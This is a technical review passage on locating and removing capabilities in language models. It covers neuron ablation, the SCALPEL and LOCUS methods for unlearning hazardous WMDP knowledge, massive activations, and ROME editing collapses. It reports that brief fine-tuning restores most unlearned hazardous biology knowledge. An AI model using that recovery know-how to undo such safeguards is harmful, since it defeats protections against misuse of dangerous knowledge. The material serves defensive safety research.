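As expected, models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results.

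Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might only reflect the words. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks but does represent the meanings of the words in them. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Specialization in the larger models therefore seems to depend on their ability to do the tasks.

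The separation isn't complete. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than chance would produce. The ablations also left a lot of ability intact. Average accuracy started between 81% and 85% in each domain, so a 26% drop leaves about 60%.

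The study shows that many of the units that vary are specialized, and a developer who wants to remove one capability can leave the constant units alone. The study can't show that shared components are unimportant, because its scoring ignores units that stay constant.

### Leaving out the common neurons

Another approach is to find the neurons that matter for each task and discard any that several tasks share. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, tried this on four tasks: classifying names, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. They used LLaMA 2 at two sizes and Baichuan 2-7B.

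The NeuronLLM method starts from five multiple-choice questions per task. It shuffles the options of each question into three versions, so that lucky guesses add little to a neuron's score. It then raises each MLP neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 16 steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the correct option. Neurons with large positive totals are "good" for the task, and those with large negative totals are "bad". To degrade a task, the researchers zeroed good neurons and doubled the activations of bad ones, changing 100 neurons altogether. Changing these neurons, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in LLaMA 2-7B, cut average accuracy by about half, to roughly the 25% expected from guessing.

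Some neurons turned up in the sets for several tasks. Li, Pang and colleagues call a neuron common if it appears for more than one of the four, which is a much lower bar than being active on nearly every input. They tried changing 100 common neurons instead, with these average drops relative to the original accuracy:

| Model | 100 neurons chosen for each task | 100 common neurons |
|---|---|---|
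| LLaMA 2-7B | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 33.0% | 14.5% |

With the common neurons excluded, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. This supports the idea that a developer can filter out shared units before removing anything. The Baichuan result is less encouraging, since intervening on the common neurons did about as much damage as intervening on the ones chosen for each task. But all four tasks use the same format, with four lettered options and a worked example, so some of the common neurons may be ones that handle multiple-choice questions. Removing a capability wouldn't require changing those neurons.

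Excluding common neurons also doesn't guarantee that the remaining neurons have no effect on other tasks. In LLaMA 2-7B, Li, Pang and colleagues found that using a task's specific neurons to improve performance on it could make performance on another task worse. A neuron can affect a task without being among the most important neurons for it.

### SCALPEL

If features are directions rather than single neurons, removing even a well-chosen neuron may remove too much. Some methods therefore define a capability as a low-dimensional subspace, which contains all combinations of a few directions, and remove only that subspace.

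Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, freeze the original weights and learn a small correction to each attention and MLP matrix. A matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. They use $r = 2$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $A$ and $B$ together hold 16,384 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$, and the correction can push the output in only two directions.

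Training reduces the gap between a correct answer $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$,

$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

until the model can no longer tell them apart. For translation, the pair might be "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello". A penalty keeps the correction's output small on general text, and two more keep its weights small and sparse. Oddly, the loss as written doesn't stop at equality. It keeps falling if the model starts to prefer the wrong answer, and a model that reliably picks wrong answers still has the knowledge to pick right ones. The penalties may prevent this, but they weren't designed for it.

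SCALPEL lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on five target tasks by between 20 and 43 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to its original 11.1, and the average score across 24 kinds of task, originally 50%, ended between 47% and 50%. The largest drop was on working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. On that task, eight rival methods raised perplexity to between 19.7 and 210. The comparison is a little unfair, because those methods only located important components, which the researchers then corrupted with noise, while SCALPEL is explicitly trained to preserve the model's handling of general text.

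The method also worked to some degree on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 10 points in Qwen3-4B to 38 points in Ministral-8B, and perplexity rose by at most 0.25.

These numbers are noisy, since each test set has only about 20 to 40 questions. For the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the commonsense score dropped 21 points in one experiment and 36 in another. With $r$ set to 1, 4 or 8, the drop was only 3 points, or about one question. Fu and colleagues take the weaker results at higher ranks as evidence that capabilities are low-dimensional, but a correction with $r = 8$ can do anything that one with $r = 2$ can, so the difference must come from the training or from chance. In the main experiments, they also didn't try to restore what SCALPEL removed.

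### LOCUS

Das and Roy (2026) provide a more relevant test in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, because they target hazardous knowledge and then try to recover it. Their method, LOCUS, starts from pairs of questions on the same topic, one hazardous and one harmless. A language model wrote the harmless versions, and the researchers checked a tenth of the accepted ones by hand.

LOCUS first looks for the parts of the model that matter most to the capability. It runs the model on the hazardous question, replaces one component's activations with those from the harmless question, and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls. It also makes the opposite swap and adds the two effects. The search narrows from layers to attention and MLP blocks and then to single matrices, keeping the top 20% at each stage. Within the remaining matrices, LOCUS selects the 1% of weights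 that most affect the hazardous answers.

The next stage looks for directions. For each pair $i$, LOCUS subtracts the harmless activation from the hazardous one,

$$\delta_i = a_i^{\text{hazardous}} - a_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

and finds the directions along which these differences are largest. Anything that is the same in both cancels. If the activations are (50, 4) and (50, 0.2), the difference is (0, 3.8), and the large shared value is gone. LOCUS then removes from these directions any part that lies in the main subspace of ordinary text. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions that remain, each selected matrix becomes

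$$W' = W(I - \lambda QQ^{\top})$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the matrix ignores everything in its input along $Q$.

Finally, LOCUS raises the loss on hazardous questions over 100 training steps that change only the selected weights. Before each step, it subtracts the part of the update that would affect the loss on retained text. Sondej and Yang's CIR has a similar aim but filters out directions that are common in the forget texts.

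Das and Roy tested LOCUS on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct, using the WMDP questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with an attack that fine-tuned the model on 100 other biology questions for 100 steps:

| Method | Average WMDP accuracy | General performance retained | Biology accuracy before attack | Biology accuracy after attack |
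|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% | 64.8% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.9% | 94.0% | 42.3% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% |

The other two models kept 95.1% and 95.5% of their general performance, averaged over five benchmarks. These figures are for removing one hazard at a time, and removing all three from the same model would probably reduce general performance more. The removal was also partial. Qwen3-8B still scored 38.9%, keeping more than a third of its original margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

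The retention figures are somewhat unreliable. In a separate sweep, accuracy on the hazards was 41.2% and retention was 96.1% with 1% of the weights editable (the default), compared with 38.8% and 91.8% with 5% editable. The headline result combines nearly the best forgetting with nearly the best retention, which neither setting in the sweep achieved. The published benchmark scores for gradient ascent also give about 79% retention by the paper's own formula, not 87.4%. That error makes LOCUS look less impressive than it should, but it is another reason not to rely on small differences.

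Selecting the right components seems to matter most. Leaving out that stage worsened the results more than leaving out either of the others, and at small budgets, editing the selected matrices generally lowered hazardous accuracy much more than editing random ones. Protecting the directions used for ordinary text helped less, raising retention from 94.8% to 95.7% at about 43% hazardous accuracy.

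Even so, the effect was only loosely concentrated. The top 20% of components accounted for 58% of the measured effect in Qwen3-8B and 47% in Phi-4-mini, with the rest spread across the other components. The subspace also needed several directions. In the main rank experiment, hazardous accuracy was 52.4% with one direction and 41.0% with eight, and adding more made little difference.

LOCUS slowed recovery but didn't prevent it. After 25 steps of the attack, Qwen3-8B's biology accuracy was 44.5% with LOCUS and 61.0% with gradient ascent. By 100 steps, about three quarters of the lost accuracy had returned in all three models. Das and Roy had trained simple classifiers to read the answers from Qwen3-8B's activations. These scored 31.5% in the edited middle layers, compared with over 76% in late layers of the original model. But fine-tuning on related questions restored so much accuracy so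 quickly that the knowledge must have survived in some other form or place. Das and Roy didn't compare LOCUS with CIR, which held biology accuracy to about 30% after an attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Cleaner neurons

Researchers turned to subspaces partly because they thought single neurons each responded to too many unrelated things to be useful units of study. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much longer list.

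Several recent results suggest this was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so tracing how a model reaches an answer need not involve more neurons than features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

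This favors pruning, with some complications. If a neuron's positive activations mean one thing and its negative activations another, zeroing it removes both, so clipping only the positive activations would be more precise. A neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones in different texts, and deleting it would then affect both kinds of text. Even if 90% of neurons have a single function, a model with 400,000 neurons would still have 40,000 that do not.

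A larger problem is that a component with only one function can still serve more than one capability. A neuron might respond only to viral proteins, for example, but people need to know about viral proteins both to design vaccines and to make viruses more dangerous.

### Dangerous knowledge and its neighbours

Most of the separations in these experiments are between very different domains, such as code and prose, or grammar and physics. A developer worried about biological weapons has to separate dangerous virology from the virology taught in a medical degree. Success with distant domains is little evidence about whether that is possible.

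The same experiments also give some reasons to doubt this view. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate code from general text. The 25.9% drop that Han and colleagues measured was on other tasks in the same domain, so it would be collateral damage for a developer who wants to remove only one task. Ablating the top neurons for one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on the other formal-reasoning tasks by 32.0%.

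In Das and Roy's tests, removing one hazard with LOCUS had little effect on the others. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered its computer-security score by 0.5 points and its chemistry score by 0.6. The subspaces for pairs of hazards overlapped by only about 0.08 to 0.10, where 1 means identical subspaces. But each hazard's subspace overlapped more with the subspace of ordinary text, at roughly 0.19 to 0.32. Part of this difference may be due to size, because the ordinary-text subspace could have up to 64 directions and the hazard subspaces in this comparison had 16.

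Neither result measures performance on harmless biology separately. Das and Roy measured retained performance on general text, commonsense questions and broad exams such as MMLU, where a model can do badly in a few subjects without changing its average much. SCALPEL's average can also hide such losses, since a fall of 3 points across 24 kinds of task could mean that three closely related kinds lost 24 points each.

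Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove without damaging closely related knowledge, as relative-importance scoring shows. Suppose a neuron that responds to viral proteins has an average activation of 4 on dangerous papers, 3.5 on ordinary virology and 0.2 on general text. If the retain set is general text, the ratio of dangerous to retain activation is 20, so pruning removes the neuron and damages ordinary virology. If the retain set is ordinary virology, the ratio is about 1.1, so pruning leaves the neuron in place and the model can still use it for the dangerous material. A better score can't solve this, because both uses depend on the same neuron. The dangerous material can be separated from ordinary virology only to the extent that it also relies on something ordinary virology doesn't.

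That extra part may consist mostly of particular facts, and researchers disagree about how easy those are to locate in a model. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as typically more localized than capabilities. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, concluded instead that capabilities can be localized but individual pieces of knowledge can't. If they are right, it may be easier to find the neurons for biology as a whole than those for one dangerous step in a laboratory procedure.

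LOCUS's matched questions would make a good direct test. Das and Roy used the harmless versions to find what to remove, but they could set some aside and measure the model's accuracy on them before and after removal. If accuracy fell nearly as much on these as on the hazardous versions, LOCUS would be removing harmless knowledge of the topic along with the hazardous knowledge.

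## Whether collapse after zeroing shows shared computation or a missing constant

When a model collapses after someone zeroes a unit, the unit may have been performing a computation that every task needs, or it may just have been supplying a fixed number that later layers rely on. The difference matters for capability removal because a fixed number contains no knowledge of virology or French, and a developer can put it back. A simple test is to set the unit's output to a typical value instead of zero. This repaired nearly all the damage for massive activations but didn't raise any score above zero for keystone channels.

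### Massive activations behave like constants

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They set them either to zero or to their averages over 100 sequences of other text. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, web pages and books, and average accuracy on five tests in which the model chooses between given answers:

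| Model | Massive activations | Wikipedia | Web pages | Books | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
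| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Three of the five tests have two options and the other two usually have four, so guessing would score about 40% on average, and the models that collapsed did no better than that. The infinite perplexity probably comes from numerical overflow, since Owen and colleagues got a finite value for LLaMA2-7B with the start-of-text token included.

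Owen and colleagues also replaced massive activations with their averages in all 17 of their models that have them. They used one average for the first token and another for later tokens, because the activations differ greatly in size between the two. Perplexity on Wikipedia text never changed by more than 0.02, and it didn't change at all in Mistral-7B, where zeroing had been disastrous.

Image transformers show the same pattern. Some have "registers", which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's features with averages at every layer of four such models, and image classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

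They also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave it a direct way to store a constant. It performed as well as the standard model and never developed massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced this in GPT-2 but not in a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra keys and values and 1,416 without them. The replacement experiments are therefore stronger evidence that massive activations act as constants than the training experiments are.

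### What zeroing does to the rest of the vector

Normalization helps to explain why the two replacements have such different effects. Suppose that a token in LLaMA2-7B has massive values of 2,622 and 1,547, and that each of its other 4,094 coordinates has a magnitude of 0.5, which is an assumption. Normalization then divides every coordinate by the root mean square,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2622^2 + 1547^2 + 4094 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 48$$

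These are the magnitudes after normalization, leaving out the learned scaling factors:

| Change to the two massive values | First | Second | Each other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.011 |
| Set to averages (2,557 and 1,507) | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.011 |
| Both halved | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.021 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Zeroing removes the two large values and also makes every other coordinate about 95 times as large. The factor would be about 240 if the others started at 0.2 and about 48 if they started at 1.0. The new vector is almost at right angles to the old one. Attention heads that used to receive nearly the same input from this token in every prompt now receive amplified remnants of whatever word came first. The resulting collapse is therefore very weak evidence of how much information the two values held.

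The table also suggests that massive activations should tolerate rescaling if they change together and stay much larger than everything else. This is an inference, and it is complicated by the late layers, which normally cancel the massive values and would then subtract too much.

Normalization could explain an odd result from Raman and colleagues. Zeroing the massive values in the output of the MLP that creates them raised LLaMA3.2-3B's perplexity from 5.57 to over a million, but zeroing the massive values one step earlier, before the MLP's second matrix, raised it only to 6.24. In one example, the earlier intervention cut the largest outputs from 328 and −303 to 24 and −22. Their ratio barely changed, so a token that carries them could still resemble the original sink after normalization. This is only a guess, because Raman and colleagues didn't measure attention after this change.

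It also matters which mean replaces the activations. In their paper, replacing the MLP's massive outputs in LLaMA3.1-8B with a mean gave a perplexity of 21,281, nearly as bad as the 21,601 from zeroing them. But they used the mean of the whole tensor, which is presumably close to zero, rather than the usual value of the units they replaced, so the result doesn't contradict the other two studies.

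### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's output can harm a model. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the output held about the current text. "Spoofing" occurs when the replacement gives later parts of the model a misleading input, either one that makes the text look like a different text or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zeroing a massive activation is probably harmful mainly through spoofing.

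To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they search for the constant that does the least damage,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction for text $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the unit fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. They start from the unit's average value and improve it by gradient descent. Every constant deletes the same information, since none of them depends on the text. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must therefore come from spoofing.

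They tested this on GPT-2, using sentences in which one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. For the median attention head or MLP, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Zeroing therefore overstated the importance of a typical component about ninefold. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also describes zeroing as too aggressive, because the researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

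Fixing a unit at its average can also mislead, though less badly than zeroing it. If the model still fails, some other constant might work.

### Keystone channels fail the same test

Ji and colleagues replaced the 90 keystone channels of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with constants. Each constant was the channel's activation on one of their four detection prompts, either averaged over the model's response or taken at the first generated token. All eight resulting sets of constants left accuracy at zero on all four benchmarks. Constants from the mathematics prompt failed even on mathematics, so a mismatch between tasks can't be the reason. They conclude that the model needs the channels' precise values at each token.

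They also multiplied the outputs of all keystone channels by a common factor in two Qwen2.5 models. Factors very close to one made little difference, but the combined benchmark score fell steeply as the factor moved further from one in either direction. When they scaled random channels instead, the score held up over a much wider range of factors. If the normalization arithmetic is a good guide, massive activations should be far less sensitive to this kind of scaling than keystone channels are.

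In a third test, they replaced each keystone channel with a random one from the same layer and matrix. Accuracy was again zero. In the Llama model, perplexity on web text averaged 3,647, compared with 522 after zeroing, so replacing the channels did more damage than zeroing them. This looks like spoofing, meaning that the rest of the model used the replacements' output as if it came from the original channels.

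These failures are a little surprising, because Ji and colleagues found that the keystone channels have activations that are large on average and vary relatively little. One possible explanation is that they select channels by absolute value. A channel that alternates between 10 and −10 has a steady magnitude of 10, but its average is zero and no constant can replace it. If their measure of variation also ignores signs, such a channel would appear to vary little.

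### Why the results differ

Sun and colleagues fixed up to four numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, at one or two tokens in one layer, whereas Ji and colleagues fixed 90 channels across attention and MLPs throughout the network while the model was writing its answers. Small errors in many channels could add up, and each layer would pass them on to the next. But replacing many values at once isn't necessarily harmful. The image transformers kept working with all their registers fixed at every layer, presumably because the registers were close to constant.

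The choice of constants may also have made the keystone channels look harder to replace than they are. Both kinds of constant were calculated from generated tokens, but massive activations mostly occur at the first token of the input. Suppose a channel outputs 300 at the first token and 0.3 at every other. Its average over the response is 0.3, and fixing it at that value everywhere removes the large value almost as completely as zeroing. Yet two constants, one for the first token and one for the rest, would reproduce the channel perfectly. This would matter only if some keystone channels help to create massive activations and the replacement also covered the prompt. Ji and colleagues don't establish whether either condition held, and they didn't use separate constants for the first token as Owen and colleagues did.

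They also report only accuracy for these replacements. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a constant that repaired most of the damage would look the same as one that repaired none. Perplexity could have distinguished the two.

The experiment is still reasonable evidence that the keystone channels aren't all simple constants. If they aren't, some of their outputs must carry information that changes from token to token. That information could be very general, such as a word's position or whether a sentence is about to end. Removing it would hurt performance on every task, but it wouldn't be knowledge of mathematics or biology.

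### Scores below chance

A model that had only forgotten the answers would still score near 25% on MMLU by guessing among the four options. Its chance of getting even 100 questions all wrong would be about one in three trillion. A model that scores zero must therefore be producing output that the grading program can't read, unless it systematically avoids the right answers, which seems unlikely. Ji and colleagues prompt the model to answer MMLU questions with a single line in a fixed format, with the chosen letter in brackets. A model that outputs repeated fragments instead gets no credit, even if it would have ranked the right letter first.

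The scores depend heavily on the scoring method. LLaMA2-7B with its massive activations zeroed had infinite perplexity but still scored 36.75%, because it only had to choose between given answers. Qwen3-8B scored 0% with its keystone channels zeroed, although its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. An intact Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, has a higher perplexity of 29.97 but scores 53.0% on MMLU and 72.0% on mathematics. Qwen3-8B is therefore unlikely to have lost all its knowledge.

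Ji and colleagues' random ablations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support the same conclusion. With 71,936 random channels zeroed, the model had a perplexity of 447 on web text and scored 18.6% on MMLU, about what it would get by guessing on three quarters of the questions and giving no readable answer to the rest. With only the 90 keystone channels zeroed, it had a similar perplexity of 522 but scored zero. The keystone channels seem to matter especially for writing an answer, beyond their effect on general prediction.

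Broken answer generation may therefore explain part of the collapse, although this is an inference. Perplexity tests supply the correct earlier text at every step, so errors don't accumulate as they do when the model writes its own answer. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the answer, the chance of finishing without derailing falls from 99% for a one-token answer to less than 1% for a 500-token answer. A modest loss of quality at each token can in this way ruin long mathematical solutions, as well as multiple-choice answers if the model reasons at length before choosing.

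This explanation works best for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose perplexity rose only slightly. It can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose perplexity rose more than a thousandfold, because that model could no longer predict even text that someone else had written.

### Controls that would settle it

The most useful control for the keystone channels would be to replace their values with the best constants found by Li and Janson's method, allowing separate constants for the first token and for later ones. If the model recovered, the channels would mainly be supplying constants. If it didn't, their variation from token to token would matter, and the next step would be to find out what it represents.

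Swapping activations between texts could help show what the channels carry. A researcher could replace the channels' values, token by token, with those from a different problem, and compare swaps within a task with swaps between tasks. If values from another mathematics problem and values from a history question harmed performance on a mathematics problem equally, the channels would probably be carrying general information. If the history values did much more harm, the channels would be carrying something about the task itself.

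Another control would test the model without requiring it to write. After zeroing the keystone channels, a researcher could give the model each MMLU question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters. Qwen3-8B normally scores 82.1%. A score near that would mean that the model's knowledge had survived and only its writing had failed, while a score near 25%, the chance level, would mean that the damage extended beyond writing. For mathematics and programming, the researcher could feed the damaged model correct answers written by the intact one and measure the loss at each token. Loss concentrated at a few points, such as the start or end of an answer, would suggest a problem with format, while high loss throughout the reasoning would suggest damage to the capability.

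The choice of comparison units matters as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each set of units $S$ with a random set $C$ that has the same number of units of each type, and count only the additional damage:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } C - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Their main conclusions were the same whether they zeroed the units or set them to their average activations, so zeroing doesn't always mislead. For keystone channels, the random set should also have activations of matching size.

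## Whether real removal methods disturb the critical units

A critical unit can interfere with removing a capability only if the removal changes that unit. The two closest documented cases were accidents. A popular editing method sometimes ruined a model with a single edit because of how the method's code handled the first token, and a method for pruning rarely used experts sometimes deleted super experts. Both problems have simple fixes. Ordinary unlearning usually damages a model gradually, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on the critical units.

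### Edits that ruined the whole model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied single edits to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b with ROME, Meng and colleagues' rank-one editing method. They used CounterFact, a standard set of true statements with false replacements, and for a few of its facts one edit was enough to ruin each model. GPT-J also broke when they edited it to record that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. It wrote nonsense and scored close to chance on three benchmarks.

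The usual check for side effects, which tests unrelated facts, can miss such a collapse. In GPT-2-XL, an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft passed this check perfectly, but the edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto failed the check, yet left perplexity at 68 and the PIQA score at 70.8%.

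Two groups traced the failures to the same flaw in ROME's code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. To make an edit hold in different contexts, ROME puts various random texts before the subject and averages the resulting keys (the MLP's activations for the subject) into $\bar{k}$. The formula should use $\bar{k}$ throughout. In some places, the code instead used $k^u$, the key from the prompt with nothing added:

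$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk^u)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}k^u}$$

With a single key, the denominator is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive and rarely tiny. With two keys, it measures how much they overlap, and an overlap close to zero makes the update very large. Suppose an unrelated key $k$ has an overlap $(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}k$ of 0.5. The output for $k$ then moves 5% as far as the output for the edited fact if the denominator is 9.6, but 12.5 times as far if it is 0.04.

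Those two denominators are the averages that Yang and colleagues measured in GPT-2-XL for normal edits and for edits that caused a collapse. The perplexities in this table are the highest that any of the damaging facts produced:

| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, damaging edits | Original perplexity | Perplexity after ROME | Perplexity with consistent keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
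| GPT-2-XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.77 | 26,085 | 70.71 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.04 | 25,909 | 51.77 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.18 | 10,575 | 33.20 |

In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the damaging facts had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. For these facts, the bare key comes from the first token, while the averaged key comes from later positions. First-token keys in GPT-2-XL are bunched together, far from the rest. At the edited layer, their average distance from their own centre is 0.578, compared with 13.895 for later tokens.

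Massive activations could cause this bunching, because after normalization they make the first token's vector nearly identical for every word. This is an inference, and Yang and colleagues found no such bunching in Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b. These three models normally begin every text with a special token, which keeps the subject out of first position. Without that token, the same edits that had ruined GPT-2-XL and GPT-J ruined these models too.

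The pattern also holds for new facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) made three edits to GPT-2-XL. Editing "China" at the start of a prompt raised perplexity 50-fold. Editing "Sri Lanka", also at the start but longer than one token, did no harm, and neither did editing "Germany" in the middle of a prompt.

### Repairs and loose ends

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses, but many of the edits that had caused them then failed. In GPT-2-XL, only 5.2% of these edits succeeded, because the test prompts still put the subject first, where its key is different. Adding random text before the test prompts raised this to 100%, though only 16.9% of the edits worked on reworded prompts.

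The repair helped much more when there were many edits. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. At the end, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 62.4% of cases with the original code and 97.9% with the repaired code.

In Llama2-7b, the failures had a different pattern, which Yang and colleagues did not explain. Only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts broke this model, and all 21 had subjects ending in a period. Massive activations are a likely but apparently untested explanation here too, since this model also has them at the first period in a text. In a bare prompt, the subject's period is the first one. The added texts that Gupta and colleagues give as examples all contain a period, so the subject's period would come second and have an ordinary key.

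The unusual first token probably caused an arithmetic error in ROME, and the resulting update was big enough to swamp everything else. The formula suggests that ROME did not destroy a critical unit. However small the denominator is, the output for the bare key moves exactly to $v_*$, as intended, and the enormous changes fall on other keys, including those of ordinary tokens. In GPT-2-XL, the edit is also in layer 17, while the first-token vectors start to bunch together after layer 8, so the edit can't prevent the bunching.

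Gupta and colleagues also tried another repair, using the bare key throughout, and the result supports this reading. When a one-token subject comes first, this repair stores the new fact under a key that nearly every first token shares, so it should change the MLP's output at the start of almost any text. Yet GPT-J kept its general abilities through a long run of edits, including facts that had ruined the model when the original code inserted them. A model can probably tolerate some change at the sink position, perhaps because one MLP's contribution is small compared with the massive activations already there.

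General performance still declines as edits accumulate. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds, using a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. Performance was stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. Over these rounds, the edited matrices' dominant singular directions, along which a matrix amplifies its input most, rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals.

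Filtering out the parts of each update that affected those directions kept the model stable through 10,000 edits. This fits better with the view that sharing is spread across whole representations than with the view that a few units are the obstacle. A sudden collapse is also weak evidence that a method has disturbed a critical unit, since the damage here had built up over many rounds.

### Pruning experts that look idle

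Expert pruning provides a clearer case. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (October 2026), Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues studied two mixture-of-experts models that label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. They adapted each model to the task without changing its weights, using either an automatically rewritten instruction or 100, 200 or 500 learned vectors. They added the vectors either at the input (prompt tuning) or as extra keys and values in every layer (prefix tuning).

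For each version, they counted how often the router chose each expert on 500 comments, then removed the least-used half or three quarters of the experts in every layer. The least-used half handled only 2–13% of the routing, but it could still include critical experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends its three super experts only 0.1 to 1.3 times an average expert's share of tokens. A super expert produces its extreme output at one early token, so how often the router chooses it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it.

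They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its labels matched the correct ones. A model that writes nothing readable gets 0.330, because about a third of the comments have no correct label and an unreadable answer counts as no label. These are some of the results for Qwen:

| Version | Experts removed | Super experts among them | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 50% | 2 | 0.466 | 0.575 |
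| Original instruction | 75% | 3 | 0.466 | 0.330 |
| Rewritten instruction | 50% | 1 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Rewritten instruction | 75% | 3 | 0.728 | 0.330 |
| Prompt tuning, 200 vectors | 50% | 2 | 0.816 | 0.330 |
| Same, super experts spared | 50% | 0 | 0.816 | 0.803 |
| Prompt tuning, 500 vectors | 75% | 2 | 0.828 | 0.450 |
| Prefix tuning, 200 vectors | 50% | 2 | 0.802 | 0.611 |
| Prefix tuning, 500 vectors | 50% | 3 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
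| Same, super experts spared | 50% | 0 | 0.805 | 0.768 |

In the two "spared" rows, Aleksandrov and colleagues kept the super experts and removed the same number of other experts instead, with almost the same total share of the routing. Both models recovered nearly all of their original performance, so the collapse came from losing the super experts, not from losing half of all experts. This is good causal evidence, though it covers only two versions of one model on one task.

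In all five cases where pruning removed all three super experts, every answer became unreadable. In four other rows of the table, pruning removed the same two super experts, but only the version with 200 prompt vectors stopped giving readable answers. It is unclear why this version was more fragile, since its super experts produced outputs of about the usual size before pruning.

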